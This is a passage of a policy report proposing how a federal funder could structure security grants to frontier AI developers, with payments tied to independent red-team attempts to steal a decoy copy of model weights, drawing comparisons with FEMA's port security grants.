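Bills in Congress would add duties but might not fill this gap. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Those reviews would examine what a model can do, so a dangerous model could pass even if it were stored on a poorly guarded server. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would require outside evaluators to review the largest developers regularly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft, would use licensed auditors.

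S. 5601, which deals with weights more directly, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft, and to recertify the information every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). A supplier with weak protection could comply by reporting it accurately. For now, a funder that wants a binding minimum level of security has to write it into the grant agreement.

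A relative risk score would also be of little use in a program for frontier developers. FEMA needs one to divide money among 131 port areas, but a program for frontier developers might have six applicants, and the funder could examine each of them directly.

Ranking could even do harm if the developers have similarly capable models. A thief who would accept any leading model will try the easiest target, so making one developer much safer leaves the other five exposed. In that case, the funder should bring all six up to a common level before paying any of them to go further.

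Frontier developers are also richer than most ports. Anthropic's proposed rules, for example, would cover only developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company of that size can usually afford better security. The argument for a grant is that the company would otherwise spend too little on security, and the funder has to check that claim.

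Hackers probe large companies far more often than terrorists attack ports, which gives evaluators more incidents to use in measuring the results of security funding. But a theft can go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that ordinary monitoring methods may not work at the speed at which AI systems move data.

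Counts of known intrusions can therefore mislead. Suppose a developer suffers ten intrusions a year and detects 20 percent of them, so it reports two. A grant then cuts intrusions to five and raises detection to 80 percent. The developer now reports four, so its security seems worse even though intrusions have halved. Controlled tests avoid this problem because the testers know every time they get in.

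### Terms to settle before the award

The funder should name the asset it wants to protect and the attacker it wants to stop, and reject projects that do not address both. The 2005 port round funded 20 projects that had scored zero on the threats the department had named. For an AI developer, the target might be to protect every copy of its most capable model's weights from attackers at SL4. Securing only the main file would do little if a researcher kept another copy on an ordinary server, and Nevo's list of attack routes includes less secure copies of sensitive data.

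Developers should then have to meet a baseline at their own expense. The same port round subsidized fences at the refinery of a Fortune 500 company that could have paid for them itself. SL3 is a reasonable baseline, since Gekker and colleagues think it can be achieved with private money within about a year. Until a final SL3 standard exists, the funder could adapt existing federal standards, such as those for cloud services that hold highly sensitive data. IFP lists several candidates but warns that they do not fully protect against the most sophisticated attackers.

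Such conditions have precedents. IFP notes that the 2009 smart-grid grants required cybersecurity plans, and that the Commerce Department can take back semiconductor subsidies from companies that break their security commitments.

Developers should pay a share of each project's cost, and the half that for-profit port applicants usually pay is a sensible starting point. The share should stay the same from one round to the next, because port applicants put off projects when they hoped for better terms. The funder should also require each developer to maintain its existing security budget, or a grant may only free money for more computing power. It is practical to check the budgets of six companies, but not those of hundreds of ports.

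The funder needs to know how secure the developer is before it signs the award. FEMA has reviewers' predictions for its port projects, but no test from before the work to compare with the result. Independent testers could try to steal a decoy file that the AI developer stores and protects exactly like the model weights, so they would never need to handle the real weights.

The first test gives developers an incentive to look weak, because a poor result makes later progress look larger. The baseline limits this, since a developer that did very badly would not qualify. The funder can remove most of the remaining incentive by paying for the final level of security rather than the improvement.

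### Terms for the work and afterward

For years, the port program measured progress mainly by how fast recipients drew down their money. Paying in stages gives the funder a better measure, because the last payments depend on whether the defenses work. IFP proposes a similar approach for energy loans, releasing money as a project reaches agreed milestones.

A developer will accept this only if it trusts the government to pay. FAS (2026) objected to a proposed federal grant rule that would let agencies end awards for reasons outside the recipient's control. Under such a rule, a company could spend heavily, pass its tests and still lose the final payment. The funder should therefore set aside the whole federal share at the start and limit its grounds for refusing to pay.

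Someone other than the developer must run the later tests. FEMA's 2026 port measures count improvements but do not specify who should confirm them. The funder should hire the testers, pay them the same fee whatever they find, and exclude any firm that designed the defenses or hopes to sell repairs.

The grant also has to allow for upkeep. Ports have had difficulty getting grants to replace worn-out equipment. Security at an AI developer may decay faster than port equipment, as staff leave, software changes and engineers create new copies of the weights. Holding back part of the payment until the developer passes a security test a year or more after completion gives it a reason to plan for maintenance. The agreement should specify who pays for upkeep after the grant ends, and a profitable company should normally pay for its own.

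Finally, the funder has to keep records that auditors can check. GAO could not check whether FEMA's environmental reviews had become faster because dates were missing. An AI security program would have the added difficulty that thieves could use a full test report as a guide. The funder could keep each report in a secure facility and give auditors with clearances full access. The public version could list the amount paid, the test dates and the combined results for all developers.

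### A $100 million example

Suppose a developer already meets SL3 and proposes a $100 million project to protect its weights from attackers at SL4. It pays half, so the federal share is at most $50 million. Before the award, testers try 40 times to steal the decoy file and succeed 22 times. Their starting points include a position outside the network, an employee's stolen password, and access to a supplier's system.

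| Stage | Federal payment | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Award | $10 million | The funder approves the design after the first test |
| Installation | $15 million | Inspectors confirm that the equipment and controls are in place |
| First retest | Up to $15 million | Result of 40 new attempts |
| Second retest, 18 months later | Up to $10 million | Result of 40 more attempts, without notice |

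Half the federal money thus depends on test results. The funder publishes the scale in advance:

| Successful thefts in 40 attempts | Share released | First retest | Second retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | $15 million | $10 million |
| 5 to 8 | 60% | $9 million | $6 million |
| 9 to 12 | 30% | $4.5 million | $3 million |
| 13 or more | None | $0 | $0 |

In the first retest, testers succeed six times, and the developer receives $9 million of the $15 million. The developer then fixes the weaknesses they used. In the second retest they succeed three times, so it receives the full $10 million. The government pays $44 million in all and the developer $56 million. If both retests had gone as badly as the first test, the government would have paid $25 million and the developer $75 million. Under FEMA's port rules, a developer that installed everything and submitted valid invoices would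 have received the full $50 million in either case.

The scale has several steps because luck affects the results. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, testers should succeed four times on average, but the developer would have a 37 percent chance of missing the top band. If there were a single pass mark at four, it would then lose the whole payment. The developer would almost always receive at least 60 percent of the payment under the stepped scale.

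If each round of tests cost $2 million, which is only an assumption, the three rounds would add $6 million to a $100 million project. That is a reasonable price for learning whether the project worked.

### What an evaluator would learn

At the end, an evaluator could answer questions that FEMA's records leave open.

| Question | Evidence from a typical port grant | Evidence from the example |
|---|---|---|
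| How secure was the site before? | Reviewers' reading of the application | Testers succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts |
| Did the work make theft harder? | The recipient's own report | Testers succeeded in 6 of 40 |
| Did the protection last? | No routine test | Testers succeeded in 3 of 40 after 18 months |
| What did the government get for its money? | A list of purchases | A fall in successful attempts from 55 to 7.5 percent, for $44 million |

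The fall from 22 to six is too large to attribute to chance if the attempts are independent. They may not be, since one weak password system could explain ten successes. The evaluator should report how many separate weaknesses the testers found as well as how often they got in.

These results still would not show that the grant caused the improvement, because the developer might have done the work anyway. With six recipients, the funder cannot compare large groups of funded and unfunded developers. But it could test all six at the start, fund three chosen by lot, and fund the others two years later.

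Suppose the average number of successful attempts falls from 22 to six at the funded developers and from 20 to 12 at those still waiting. The funded group's number would have fallen by 16 and the other group's by eight, so the grant would account for roughly half of the funded group's improvement. Six companies are too few for a precise estimate, but this gap would be better evidence than either grant program has produced. The delay leaves three developers less secure for longer, though some would have to wait anyway if the funder lacks the staff to start all six projects at once.

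### Objections to paying for test results

A developer that knows its payment depends on a test may prepare for the test and neglect everything else. The funder can reduce this by repeating only some of the earlier attacks and adding new ones. In the example, the first retest could have included 20 attacks from the original test and 20 new ones. If testers succeeded with one of the old attacks and five of the new ones, 25 percent would be a fairer estimate of the developer's weakness than the overall 15 percent. A funder that finds such a gap could base later payments on the new attacks alone.

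Even varied tests are limited, because testers have a few weeks and must obey the law, while a state may spend years on an operation and recruit the developer's employees. A good result tells the funder more about security than a receipt does, but it shows only that the developer can resist the attacks the testers tried. The funder should not describe it as proof of SL4.

Secrecy is also a problem, because thieves could use even a bare score to choose which developer to attack, and a government team may refuse to test a private company if doing so would reveal the team's methods. The funder can wait to publish until the developer has fixed its weaknesses, and then release only combined figures. The government team can tell the developer which weakness it used without handing over the tool. Auditors would have to see enough detail to confirm that the scores were reported honestly, so the audit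 office would need a few people with both clearances and technical skill.

The shortage of such people is the most serious practical objection. MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsors the bill on reviewing models before release, said outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He was discussing model tests, but testing a developer's defenses would draw on some of the same experts. Nevo says commercial testers cannot reproduce some of the methods states use. He wants the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA to lead quarterly exercises.

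Quarterly exercises at six developers would mean 24 a year. Testing each developer three times over about four years would take 18 rounds, or four to five a year, which is much more manageable. Private firms could check the SL3 baseline so that government teams can focus on the harder tests. If the funder still cannot find enough qualified testers, it should support fewer projects at a time. Otherwise it will be paying on the basis of the developers' own reports, as FEMA largely does with ports.
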